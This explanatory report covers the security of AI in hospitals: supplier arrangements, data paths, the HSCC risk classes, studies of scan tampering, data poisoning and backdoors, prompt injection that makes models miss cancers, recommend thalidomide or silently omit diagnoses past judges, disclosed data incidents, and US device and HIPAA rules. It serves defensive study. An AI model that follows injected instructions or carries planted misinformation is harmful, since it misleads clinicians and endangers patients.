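# Security of AI systems in hospitals: supplier disclosure, API authentication, detection of model changes and penetration testing

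## What AI do hospitals run, and what has to be protected?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, estimate which patients are getting worse, draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and handle scheduling and billing. Each system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Those numbers are the model weights, and the structure that holds them, such as the number and type of layers, is the model architecture. An AI product is everything a hospital deploys: the model, surrounding software, settings, prompts (text that tells a language model what to do), data connections and interfaces. The company that sells or runs the product is the supplier.

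Most US hospitals now depend on outside suppliers for AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 acute care hospitals to a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or other content. A year earlier, 32% used generative AI. Among hospitals with AI, 88% had models from third-party developers and 75% had models from the company that supplies their electronic health record (EHR), the main patient record system. About half also reported models of their own, though the researchers think most of these are commercial models that staff have adjusted. Only 55% of hospitals responded to the survey, so the exact percentages may be off, but the reliance on outside companies is too large for non-response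 to explain.

### Kinds of product

Image-reading products take a scan and return a finding, a measurement or a probability that something is wrong. Some mark up the image for the radiologist, and others reorder the reading queue so that a suspected stroke is read before a routine follow-up. Richwine and colleagues found these products in 55% of hospitals, and 73% of those hospitals got them entirely from sources other than their EHR developer.

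Risk prediction is older and more common, and 70% of hospitals use it to forecast how inpatients will fare. ONC, the US government's health IT office, defines predictive AI as statistics and machine learning that sort individuals into classes or give them a risk score, such as their risk of readmission or of missing an appointment. A model for sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to infection) might recompute a patient's score whenever new vital signs or laboratory results arrive, and raise an alert if the score exceeds a cutoff.

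Note drafting, usually sold as "ambient documentation", has become the most common use, at 73%. An app records the visit and turns the speech into text, and a language model (a model that generates text) drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 US hospitals whose EHR comes from Epic, the largest American EHR company. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to health systems that had adopted such a tool or were installing one. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations, so a weakness in any one of them would affect many hospitals at once.

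Patient chatbots are less common, at 32%. Some only give general information, but others can access the patient's record. Epic's Ask Emmie, for example, uses the patient's own chart to answer health questions, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. This means any patient can type into a system that has access to private data.

An agent doesn't only produce text. Its language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as placing an order or booking an appointment. Epic's charting tool queues orders along with the draft note, TechTarget reported, and another Epic tool finds incidental findings in chest X-ray reports and schedules the follow-up. Oracle Health's agent also creates orders and suggests billing codes, but clinicians must still review and sign the notes (TechTarget,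 *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*).

Epic's agents can now also work outside the EHR, looking up information and performing tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) reported in October in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its own systems in 2027, according to Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*. These incoming connections will use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. Brendan Keeler, a specialist in health data exchange whom Deans quotes, called it "just an API". An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to send requests to another. Keeler was talking about what such connections can do, but his remark also applies to security, because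 the receiving system must still verify the caller's identity (authentication) and determine what the caller may do (authorisation).

### Where the model runs

A model can run inside a medical device, on the hospital's own servers, or on machines that belong to the supplier or a cloud company.

Some medical devices, such as insulin pumps and ventilators, contain AI models. The manufacturer controls the software and can include a new model in a routine update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), or HSCC guide, notes that many organisations discover AI that came in through device updates or newly activated EHR features and never went through an AI-specific review.

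When a model runs on a hospital server, the hospital's staff control the machine and its network, and they can at least examine the file that holds the weights. If the model is hosted on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, the hospital sees only the input it sends and the output it receives. Many products mix these arrangements. A hosted product may also depend on another company's model, and the HSCC guide warns that such outside models can disappear without the supplier having any control over it.

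Two invented products serve as running examples from here on. Neither exists, and their details are only meant to be typical.

- The stroke model runs on a server in the hospital's data centre. It takes CT scans of the head and returns the probability of a blocked artery. Above a cutoff, the product moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and pages the stroke team.
- The note tool records visits on the clinician's phone, sends the transcript and parts of the patient's record to a hosted language model, and puts the resulting draft into the EHR.

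### The path of a request

A single request from the note tool passes through seven stages, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The clinician starts the recording. Anyone who controls the phone can copy the audio, and whatever a voice in the room says ends up in the transcript.
2. The tool fetches the medication list and recent notes from the EHR. It presents an access token, a short-lived credential that a program attaches to each request. A thief who copies the token can read whatever the token permits, which may be far more than one patient's chart.
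3. The tool assembles the prompt from the supplier's standing instructions, the transcript and the extracts from the record. Text that someone planted in a referral letter can now work on the model as if it were an instruction. This is prompt injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *AI Threat Glossary* separates the direct form, in the user's own input, from the indirect form, in documents or other content that the model processes.
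4. The prompt crosses the internet to the supplier, with another credential attached. Without encryption and a check on the receiving server's identity, an eavesdropper can read or alter the prompt. Whoever steals the credential can send requests in the hospital's name.
5. The supplier's software passes the prompt to the model, possibly at another company, and may keep a copy. People whom the hospital has never met can read the text here, edit the standing instructions, replace the weights or route the request to a different model.
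6. The draft returns and the tool writes it into the EHR, using a token that allows writing. Someone who tampers with the draft, or takes that token, can put false statements into a patient's chart.
7. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs. This is the last check, and it's a weak one when the draft reads smoothly and the clinic is running an hour late.

The stroke model's data takes a shorter path that stays inside the building. The scanner sends the images, labelled with the patient's identity, to the hospital's image archive, which forwards a copy to the AI server. Software there rescales the images, loads the weights from disk, runs the model and compares the resulting probability with the cutoff in its settings. The result then goes to the reading list and the pager. An attacker inside the network could alter the images or swap two patients' labels before they reach the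 server, change the rescaling step, replace the weights file, or block the alert to the pager. The easiest attack is probably to change the settings, since raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95 means editing one number and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

An attacker can tamper with a model long before it receives any request by corrupting its training or reference data so that it misbehaves. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* classes data poisoning as an adversarial attack, along with prompt injection, copying a model through repeated queries, and reconstructing its training data from its outputs.

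### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort what they protect under three headings, and each has a clinical meaning.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access the data. For example, a note tool might record a patient telling her doctor that her partner hits her. If the recording leaks and her partner hears it, she may be in physical danger, and resetting passwords can't undo the leak.

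Integrity means that data, settings and the model stay as they should be. If the stroke model's cutoff is wrongly set to 0.95, a scan that shows a blocked artery can score 0.8 and stay ninth in the queue while brain tissue dies. The product keeps running normally, so staff can mistake the missing alerts for a night with few strokes.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. If the AI server fails overnight, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival. The harm depends on whether the hospital still has a routine that works without the AI's alerts or has reduced its night staff because it relied on the model.

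### Why ordinary software security is necessary but incomplete

Much of the above is plain IT security. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, describes every new model that touches patient data as a new attack surface, but says the fundamentals matter most: multi-factor authentication, an inventory of systems, prompt patching and an incident plan. Those measures would stop most token thefts and most unauthorised edits to cutoffs. A hospital that lacks them has little reason to worry about exotic attacks on models, because an intruder won't need one.

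Code scanners and component lists can miss weaknesses in AI models. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a flaw to a faulty line of code and correct it, and automated tools can search the code for known mistakes. The HSCC guide describes AI weaknesses as "often behavioral, not syntactic". A stroke-detection model's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and every line can be correct even when poisoned weights make the model call certain scans clear. A code scanner finds nothing wrong because the weights file is a valid file of numbers. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's software components, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists its models, datasets and outside AI services, but neither shows how the model will behave on a given scan. To find that out, someone has to run the model, either in routine checks or in a penetration test, which is an authorised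 simulated attack with agreed scope and rules.

The other gap concerns changes to the model. Software on a hospital's own machine normally changes when somebody installs a new version, but the note tool's supplier can replace the hosted language model while the app, API address and login screen stay the same. Drafts may then be a little shorter, or may leave out that the patient denied chest pain. An unauthorised model change is any alteration to a deployed model or its settings that the hospital did not approve, whether an attacker or the supplier made it. It makes sense to include well-meant upgrades, because after one the model the hospital tested is no longer running.

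A model's performance can also fall because of drift, where the model stays the same but the patients, the equipment or clinical practice change. When a stroke model starts missing strokes, ward staff may find it hard to tell whether the cause is a new CT scanner or a tampered weights file.

### The HSCC guide and its impact classes

ASPR recommends the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guide as a practical starting point. It comes from the council's Cybersecurity Working Group, a government-recognised advisory council of more than 480 healthcare organisations, including hospitals, device makers and insurers. The council wrote the guide because hospitals struggle to verify suppliers' security and often cannot see which components came from subcontractors or open-source projects, according to its 15 April announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity*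 (2026). The guide is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee compliance with any law.

Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health, a hospital group, and Ed Gaudet, the founder and chief executive of Censinet, led the work. Censinet sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, including a tool that tracks AI in suppliers' products. In April 2026 it promoted a session on the guide as "the benchmark you'll be measured against". The contributors also include staff of companies that sell to hospitals, such as Philips and BD. An independent security team would recommend much of the same advice. But the advice includes continuous inventories and long supplier questionnaires (the guide's own has 69 questions), which Censinet's customers pay for, so a small hospital can reasonably ask how much of this it needs.

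The council's answer is to scale the effort to the harm that a failure could cause, using four impact classes.

| Impact class | What a failure could do | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No effect on care or significant finances; users spot errors easily | Email autocomplete | 0–4 |
| Medium | Harm to individual patients, though people review every output | Decision support where the clinician decides | 5–8 |
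| High | Harm to several patients or a whole department | AI-driven triage | 9–12 |
| Critical | Death, serious harm or organisation-wide breakdown | Diagnosis without physician review | 13–15 |

Staff can use an optional score, which gives the product 0 to 3 points on each of five factors: the safety impact of a wrong output, influence on clinical decisions, degree of autonomy, sensitivity of the data, and risk of bias. If the score and the written definition lead to different classes, the higher class applies. One risky step in a workflow also puts the whole use in the higher class, and clinical action without human approval makes it Critical regardless of the score.

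By these rules, the stroke model is High because it changes which patient gets attention first. It would become Critical if radiologists no longer read the scans. The note tool is Medium as long as clinicians actually review each draft. It plausibly scores 2 for safety, 1 each for influence, autonomy and bias, and 3 for data. The total of 8 is the top of the Medium range. The tool would probably become High if the supplier added a feature that queues up orders.

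The scoring can understate security risk. A product that can open every patient's record but plays no part in care might score 3 points for data and none for anything else, which makes it Low. The council does tell hospitals to categorise data sensitivity separately. A hospital that skipped that step and set its security checks by impact class alone would give the least scrutiny to a product whose token gives access to every patient's record.

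## How can hospital AI be attacked, and what has happened so far?

In experiments, researchers have altered scans, poisoned training data and steered language models into recommending dangerous drugs. Three hospital AI incidents reported in the trade press in 2026 involved no attacker. In all three, people put patient data into an AI tool without permission or by mistake. Experiments can show that an attack works under conditions the researchers arranged, but not that anyone outside the lab has the access and motive to carry it out.

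### Altered scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, ran two separate tests, and neither changed a scan that anyone was using to treat a patient.

One was a penetration test in the radiology department of a hospital that had agreed to it. The researchers got into the scanner room at night, when cleaners opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the CT scanner and the network that carries its images. They scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and manipulate the images on the way to the archive. This was easy because the images travelled unencrypted, even over a connection that nominally used encryption. Within ten minutes the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

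For the other test, they trained neural networks on public lung scans to add or remove tumours. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that some were fakes. Thirty scans had tumours added, thirty had tumours removed and twenty were unaltered. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with fake tumours and called 94% of those with erased tumours healthy. The second figure is 95.8% in the results section, but the per-patient counts add up to 81 of 90 readings, so it is safer to say "about nine in ten". A prize-winning cancer-detection model did about as badly. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. Fake tumours still fooled them 60% to 70% of the time and erased ones 87% to 90%, with the figures again varying between parts of the paper.

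Detection depended on how the fakes were made. When the researchers pasted tumours from a stored set into healthy scans, a radiologist looking for fakes spotted all ten. Image generators have improved a lot since 2019, so making a convincing fake presumably takes less skill now.

It is harder to guess whether hospital networks have improved as much. The company that supplied the hospital's image archive had more than 2,000 installations, and it told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". A hospital can check whether its own scanners encrypt their traffic. If they don't, the stroke model will score whatever images an intruder sends it, and inspecting the model won't reveal the attack. The intruder must first get onto the network. Mirsky and colleagues listed several remote ways to do this but demonstrated only the physical one.

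### Poisoned models

An attacker can poison a model without entering the hospital. In an experiment, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted false medical statements in a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The rise is modest, but the unchanged scores are a bigger worry for a hospital, because a supplier's benchmark results could look equally good whether or not the model was poisoned.

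This was a simulation, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US health research agency's patient-safety site. It doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a model that hospitals use. A real attack is possible, though. Language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", says the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team at NYU Langone ran the simulation. The team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established biomedical facts. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but roughly one in five of its flags was a false alarm.

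Poisoning may also take less data than people assumed. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. In their largest training run, this was 0.00016% of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. But Souly and colleagues' backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and their largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out both limits. Teaching a model to leave out one drug interaction but otherwise behave normally is a more delicate task, and 250 documents might not be enough for it.

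An attacker who can write to a model's weights doesn't need to tamper with its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false biomedical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, and tested the method on a set of 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. The main obstacle to this attack is ordinary access control on the server that stores the weights.

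### Instructions hidden in images

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the training data or the model's weights. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes 594 such attacks on four general-purpose models. The attacks added instructions to cancer images, or to the text sent with them, so that the model would report nothing wrong. They used 18 images of obvious, biopsy-proven cancers from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs.

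| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the added text was tiny, or so faint that a person would probably overlook it. Such text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. The team tried two defences: a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour, and a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer. Neither helped three of the models, but the ethical prompt cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

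The miss rates in the middle column of the table limit what we can conclude from this. No hospital would use a model to read scans if it missed 17% to 41% of obvious cancers, and all four models are now old. The attack also works only on models that take instructions in words. The stroke model takes no prompt and returns a probability, so it would process a sentence written across a CT slice only as an odd pattern of pixels. It is still vulnerable to the kind of image tampering that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated.

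### Dangerous advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues studied models that answer patients' questions (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, JAMA Network Open, 2025). They wrote 12 six-turn conversation scenarios and had a program secretly add text to the patient's third message. Some additions nudged the model towards a product with weak evidence behind it, such as red ginseng. Others cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a drug the patient must not have, such as thalidomide in pregnancy. The researchers ran each scenario six times on each of three small commercial models, three times with the added text and three times without, for 216 conversations in total.

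The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the added text and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which never recommended thalidomide. In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using code that changed the patient's message before it left the browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

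Five runs of one scenario are thin evidence, but the results still give some cause for concern. A more serious doubt is that code able to rewrite a patient's message in the browser can probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, however well the model resists the attack. The results matter more where an attacker controls only part of the input, such as a document the model retrieves. The researchers mention that route but didn't test it.

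Attackers can also use injection to extract data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 article about health systems, gives the example of a user who gets a badly secured chatbot to list every patient with HIV. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates the obvious risk for any patient chatbot that can open records.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

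Text planted in a patient's record can also mislead a model, though less often. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added a passage to each of 591 exam questions, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer, and counted how many correct answers switched to that wrong one. Between 22% and 29% switched with Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model whose weights anyone can download, and 52% to 61% switched with the older Llama 3.3 70B. The paper also used MedMisBench, a test of how models handle misleading medical context, introduced by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*. On that test, the rates were 16% to 43%.

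In some of the systems, several copies of a model discussed the case before deciding. This gave no consistent protection because every copy had read the same planted text. The hardest attack to stop was a note that cited a consensus among specialists. Even with the best existing defence, it succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Most defences look for instructions to the model, but this note contained none and read like something a colleague might have written.

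When Sakib and colleagues showed the models the planted passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had just followed it. A defence built on this check cut successful attacks to between 4% and 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean records. The study leaves open how the text would get into the record, but for the note tool, a referral letter containing it would be enough.

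False text in images can also still mislead AI models, at least those of 2025. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 surgical video clips with false text added. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65% to 24%. The false text could make a model miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there.

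Tests of agents support the same conclusion. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), newer models did medical tasks better than older ones but were about as easy to attack. Outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, and injection succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's task completion fell from 75% to 53%, so an attack that fails to take over an agent may still stop it from working.

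Prompt injection is still a problem, but the 94% success rate reported in JAMA Network Open is not a reliable estimate for current products, because it comes from small, old models and an attacker with unusually good access. None of the medical tests with published rates used the strongest models of late 2026, which might resist these attacks much better.

A successful injection also isn't always harmful. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) graded the answers of 13 older open models from 0 to 4 for clinical harm. More of the bad answers were only moderately harmful when the malicious text was in a retrieved document rather than in the user's question. Defences that cut the number of successful attacks didn't reliably cut severe harm. The grades are shaky because a language model assigned them, and the team counted an answer as unsafe whenever that model's output was unreadable, about 27%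 of the time.

### Would the clinician notice?

The note tool relies on a clinician to read each draft, so it matters whether a manipulated answer looks wrong. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in discharge letters that made a model leave out the patient's disease. An automated judge that saw the answers but not the letters flagged 2 of 50 answers in one version of the attack and 1 of 50 in another. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions. The answers were fluent and reassuring, and nothing in them looked wrong.

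A judge who sees only the answer cannot know what is missing, but a doctor using the note tool has just examined the patient and can, so the tool's users should do better than these figures. People most want summaries of patients they have never met, and the result applies more directly to those.

Hauke and colleagues had much more success when they used a second model to translate the first model's internal activity into plain language. The judge then flagged the omission in 49 of 50 cases in the first version of the attack and 45 of 50 in the second. The method worked less well against a hidden drug recommendation. In the most covert version, the model recommended the attacker's drug every time, and the judge caught only 7 of 50 cases. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital can't use it on a hosted model.

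### What hospitals have disclosed

Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients in October 2026 because a worker had uploaded patient data to an AI tool the institution hadn't approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

At Loma Linda University Health in California, a file was sent to an outside AI platform by mistake on 25 May, during a research study that the ethics board had approved. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the file may have held medical record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care, but no Social Security numbers, financial information or complete treatment records. Loma Linda asked the platform to delete the file.

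Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed a third case in November. According to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026), people doing radiology research had entered details of patients' imaging exams, including diagnoses and treatment plans but not names, into AI tools. Weill Cornell found no evidence that outsiders had seen the data and suspended the research.

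Nobody attacked anything in these cases, and no clinical model misbehaved. Two of them arose in research, where people handle large files of patient data and have every reason to try new tools. Better security in the hospital's own AI products would have made no difference. An approved tool that was just as convenient might have. (Leaked credentials, as in the SquareML key leak, are a separate problem that concerns authentication.)

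Three news reports can't show what is typical, and some incidents are more likely to become public than others. US privacy law generally requires hospitals to tell patients when their data is exposed, so uploads come to light, but if someone raised the stroke model's cutoff, it might never be noticed. None of the experimenters above reports a confirmed case of tampering with a clinical model in use. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), who set out to study real attackers in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, don't report one either.

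### Would attackers reach AI by the usual routes?

Rahi and colleagues used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. They picked 25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns that had targeted healthcare, and collected every technique the catalogue lists for them. This produced 1,214 records covering 333 techniques. Each record means that a group that has attacked healthcare used the technique somewhere, not necessarily in a hospital.

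Twelve of the 44 used valid accounts, which means logging in with real credentials, usually stolen ones. Fifteen techniques in the researchers' table are more common. The most common, with 22 of the 44, is copying tools onto a machine the attacker has already broken into. Valid accounts get special attention because they're hard to detect, since the logs look like an employee at work.

A clinical AI model runs on servers, sits behind logins and reads from databases, like other hospital systems. Groups that already break into those systems can reach the model with the same techniques, and much of the same monitoring would catch them. However, while a stolen password for a records system leads to a data breach, one for the system that manages a diagnostic model could let an intruder change the model. The only sign might be slightly worse clinical decisions.

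To connect the records to AI, the researchers used ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE has published 33 links between the two catalogues, including one for valid accounts. The researchers inferred the remaining links themselves and label them as weaker. A link means that somebody judged a technique relevant to AI, not that anyone has used it against a hospital's model. Rahi and colleagues acknowledge that existing threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

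The trends they report deserve less weight. In their data, techniques for getting into a network fell from 9.0% of the total to zero between 2017 and 2024, and techniques for staying there fell from 11.2% to zero. They conclude that attackers have turned to stealth and stolen accounts. Taken literally, though, the figures would mean that attackers have stopped breaking in. MITRE also lists the use of valid accounts in both categories, so a switch to stolen accounts couldn't have reduced either category to zero.

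The dates are a likelier explanation. The researchers date each technique to the year MITRE created its entry for the earliest group that used it. If the common ways of breaking in were already recorded in the early years, few remained to be added later. The researchers concede that their curves reflect the pace of publication as much as any change in behaviour. Some of their counts are also inconsistent. For example, the text gives 11 users of the Windows command shell, while the table gives 17.

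Whatever the trends, intruders who can reach a hospital's other systems can probably reach its AI servers too. Mirsky and colleagues hid a computer in a working hospital, and it collected staff passwords within minutes. Ordinary intrusions already do enormous damage. According to figures cited by Rahi and colleagues, the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of US medicine, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. Attackers who use frontier models may also work faster.

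### Ranking the threats by evidence

| Rank | Threat | Hospital cases cited | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff put patient data into outside AI tools | Three disclosed in 2026 | None needed |
| 2 | Intruders reach AI through stolen accounts or known software flaws | Many against other systems, none against a clinical model | Interception of a dummy's scan and of staff passwords in a working hospital |
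| 3 | Prompt injection | None | Several teams, many models, success rates from under 10% to 100% |
| 4 | Altered scans | None | One trial with three radiologists |
| 5 | Poisoned training data or altered weights | None | Simulations, mostly with small or crude effects |

Ranking intrusion (second row) above prompt injection (third row) is a matter of judgement. Far more experiments involving AI directly have been done on prompt injection, but criminals already break into hospital systems every week, and only the last step of an intrusion, from the server to the model, is a guess.

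Poisoning comes last partly because it would be so hard to notice, so its position is weak evidence of how often it happens. The order still seems about right for setting priorities. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an August 2026 framework for clinical use, also ranks prompt injection ahead of poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. An attacker may be able to inject a prompt just by sending the hospital a letter, without the access to training data or model weights that poisoning requires.

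Which attacks matter most depends on the product. The note tool reads outside text and holds access tokens for the EHR, so prompt injection and stolen credentials both matter, and a tester would probably start there. The stroke model can't follow written instructions, so its owner should worry first about who can log in to the server and whether the scans arrive unaltered.

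## What do the law and official guidance require?

A supplier's legal duties on security depend mostly on whether its product is a medical device. This is decided by the product's intended purpose, regardless of its technology, and software meant to help diagnose or treat disease usually qualifies. Device law binds manufacturers. Data-protection law applies to any product that handles patient records, and it binds both the hospital and the companies that process data for it. Regulators and buyers also use a large body of official guidance as a standard, though it is not legally binding.

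### US device law

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding rule on device security in the United States. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, counts a device as able to connect if it has a USB or ethernet port, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online (*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, 2026). A supplier therefore can't avoid the law by telling hospitals to keep an AI server off the internet.

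A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has to show the FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including how the company will disclose them;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with patches on a regular cycle and faster ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- an SBOM.

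The FDA counts update servers as related systems, so the law also covers the servers that would deliver a new version of the stroke model.

The FDA's current guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, recommends how manufacturers can meet these duties. The FDA asks for a penetration test report that gives the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the test, the FDA asks for the firm's original report. It also recommends further testing after release at intervals that depend on the risk, such as once a year. A manufacturer may choose another approach, but the FDA can reject a product whose security it finds inadequate. The FDA's example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. Most manufacturers probably treat the recommendations as nearly compulsory.

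The manufacturer owes these documents to the FDA, so the hospital may not receive all of them. The agency recommends that users receive the SBOM, a list of network ports, a description of the logs and the date when support ends. The penetration test report isn't on that list, so a hospital that wants to read it has to ask the supplier.

Section 524B also applies only when a manufacturer files an application, and it excludes applications filed before 29 March 2023. An older product can therefore stay in use without meeting it until the manufacturer makes a change big enough to need a new filing.

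The FDA's treatment of changes is a bigger problem for AI. It lists an algorithm change that doesn't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so the manufacturer can submit much less security documentation. This makes sense for ordinary software, but a retrained model seems to fit the description too, and retraining is when poisoned data would get in. Unless the change falls under a plan the FDA approved in advance, the agency may still review the new model's accuracy, but that review wouldn't necessarily reveal a backdoor.

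### The FDA's AI draft

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) does deal with attacks on models, but it is a draft, and the agency's page for it carries the words "Not for implementation". The law firm Hunton listed its AI-specific threats in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*:

- data poisoning;
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker infers details of a model or copies it;
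- model evasion, which uses inputs crafted to deceive the model;
- data leakage;
- overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones;
- bias that an attacker introduces, for instance by manipulating the training data;
- performance drift that an attacker causes by changing the underlying data.

Faegre Drinker, a second firm, lists the same seven risks in *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Under the draft, manufacturers of cyber devices would address these risks in their applications. The list does not include prompt injection. This matters little for the stroke model, but a device built on a language model could address all seven risks and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

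The draft is almost two years old and still not final. On 1 October 2026 the FDA listed the final version as a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). These priorities are not deadlines, and one document on the list was carried over from the year before.

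So far there is only a discussion paper on generative AI, which the FDA (2026) released on 18 August. It sets no expectations for manufacturers and covers only products that are legally devices, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA is concerned that a product can evolve through changes to the model, the prompts, the retrieval of documents or the guardrails, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If it does, detecting changes to hosted models will matter much more.

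### HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is binding and covers both running examples. It requires hospitals to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. It also binds their "business associates", companies that handle such data for them, such as the note tool's supplier. Some safeguards are "required". Others, including encryption, are "addressable", which means that an organisation may decide a safeguard isn't reasonable in its case and document why. The rule doesn't mention penetration tests.

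The US health department (HHS) proposed a much stricter version on 6 January 2025, in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It would make nearly every safeguard compulsory. The department's fact sheet, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, lists the main additions:

- a penetration test at least every 12 months and a vulnerability scan at least every six;
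- encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions;
- an inventory of technology and a map of where patient data travels, both updated at least yearly;
- written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours;
- a yearly analysis by an expert, with a written certificate, showing that each business associate has the required technical safeguards in place.

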